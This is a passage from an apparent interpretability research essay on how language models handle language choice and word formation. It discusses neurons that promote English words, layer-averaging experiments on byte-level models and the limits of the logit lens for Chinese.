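Here h is the hidden state before the layer, A is what attention adds, and v is what the neuron adds. The analysis kept only the 300 neurons with the highest scores, which are neurons that promote the wrong word. Most of these mattered much less in a version of the model with multilingual tuning, so the tuning seems to have worked at least partly by weakening the promotion of English. Neurons that suppress the English word would have strongly negative scores, and running the same calculation for "flower" on prompts that the model answers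 correctly in Chinese could find them.

The one known example of suppression is the Claude 3.5 Haiku feature that promotes Romance words for "large" and suppresses the English ones. It fits the extra-step reading better, since it is specific to a group of languages and both promotes and suppresses words. But the evidence comes from attribution graphs for a few prompts. Removing single neurons is also unlikely to show which reading is right, because Arora and colleagues found no single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that controls the output language. An experiment would have to remove whole groups of neurons.

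### Models that read bytes

Some models have no tokenizer and read text as raw bytes, with one byte for each English letter. If joining fragments into words is a real stage of processing, these models should have to do much more of it than models with tokenizers.

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained such models with up to 3 billion parameters and examined one with 1 billion parameters and 28 layers. When it copied a string of English words with the spaces removed, attention in the middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and the model attended to the same position for several letters in a row. It had evidently learned to collect a word's information at one position, much as models with ordinary tokens do at a word's last token.

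They then tested whether the model could work with these units alone. For a range of layers, they replaced the hidden states of about four neighbouring bytes with their average, then went back to one state per byte. Performance recovered only when the range started at around layer 17 or later. With layers 21 to 27 averaged, the model did almost as well as normal on every task. An equivalent model with ordinary tokens did much worse under nearly every such change.

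Averaging became harmless only at a depth of about 0.6, which is surprisingly late. If the byte model joined letters into words early and then worked with whole words, averaging should have been harmless from about a third of the way up. The test is strict, though, because it fails if any layer in the range still depends on an individual byte, even when the words are already complete. The model's input also included learned vectors for short sequences of bytes, which gave it some help.

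The output end looks more like the general scheme. The byte model predicts 56.6 percent of bytes with a loss below 0.1 bits, and the bytes that are hard to predict cluster near the boundaries of its word-like units. In the comparable model with ordinary tokens, the figure was 16.3 percent. The byte model seems to do the difficult prediction at the start of a word and then spell the rest easily. But the last letters of a word are easy to guess from the first ones, so this doesn't prove that the model represents the whole word before it starts writing.

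It is also unclear how far form and content need separate layers. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) compared ordinary byte models with several designs that force some layers to work on words. The ordinary models did better than all of them on spelling and character tasks. The paper suggests alternating character-level and word-level layers instead. The experiments used only English. The researchers expect similar results for other languages in Latin script but possibly not for Chinese, which has far more characters and shorter words.

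Wang and colleagues did not compare languages in their layer experiments either, so the predictions about byte models remain untested. Bytes would still treat languages unequally, because a Hindi, Tamil or Chinese character normally takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. They would also make the logit lens nearly useless for the central question. Almost all common Chinese characters start with one of six bytes, so a lens reading just before the answer could show that the model favoured Chinese but not whether it was representing 花 in particular. Patching the concept from one prompt into another, and then having the model generate all three bytes, would avoid the problem.
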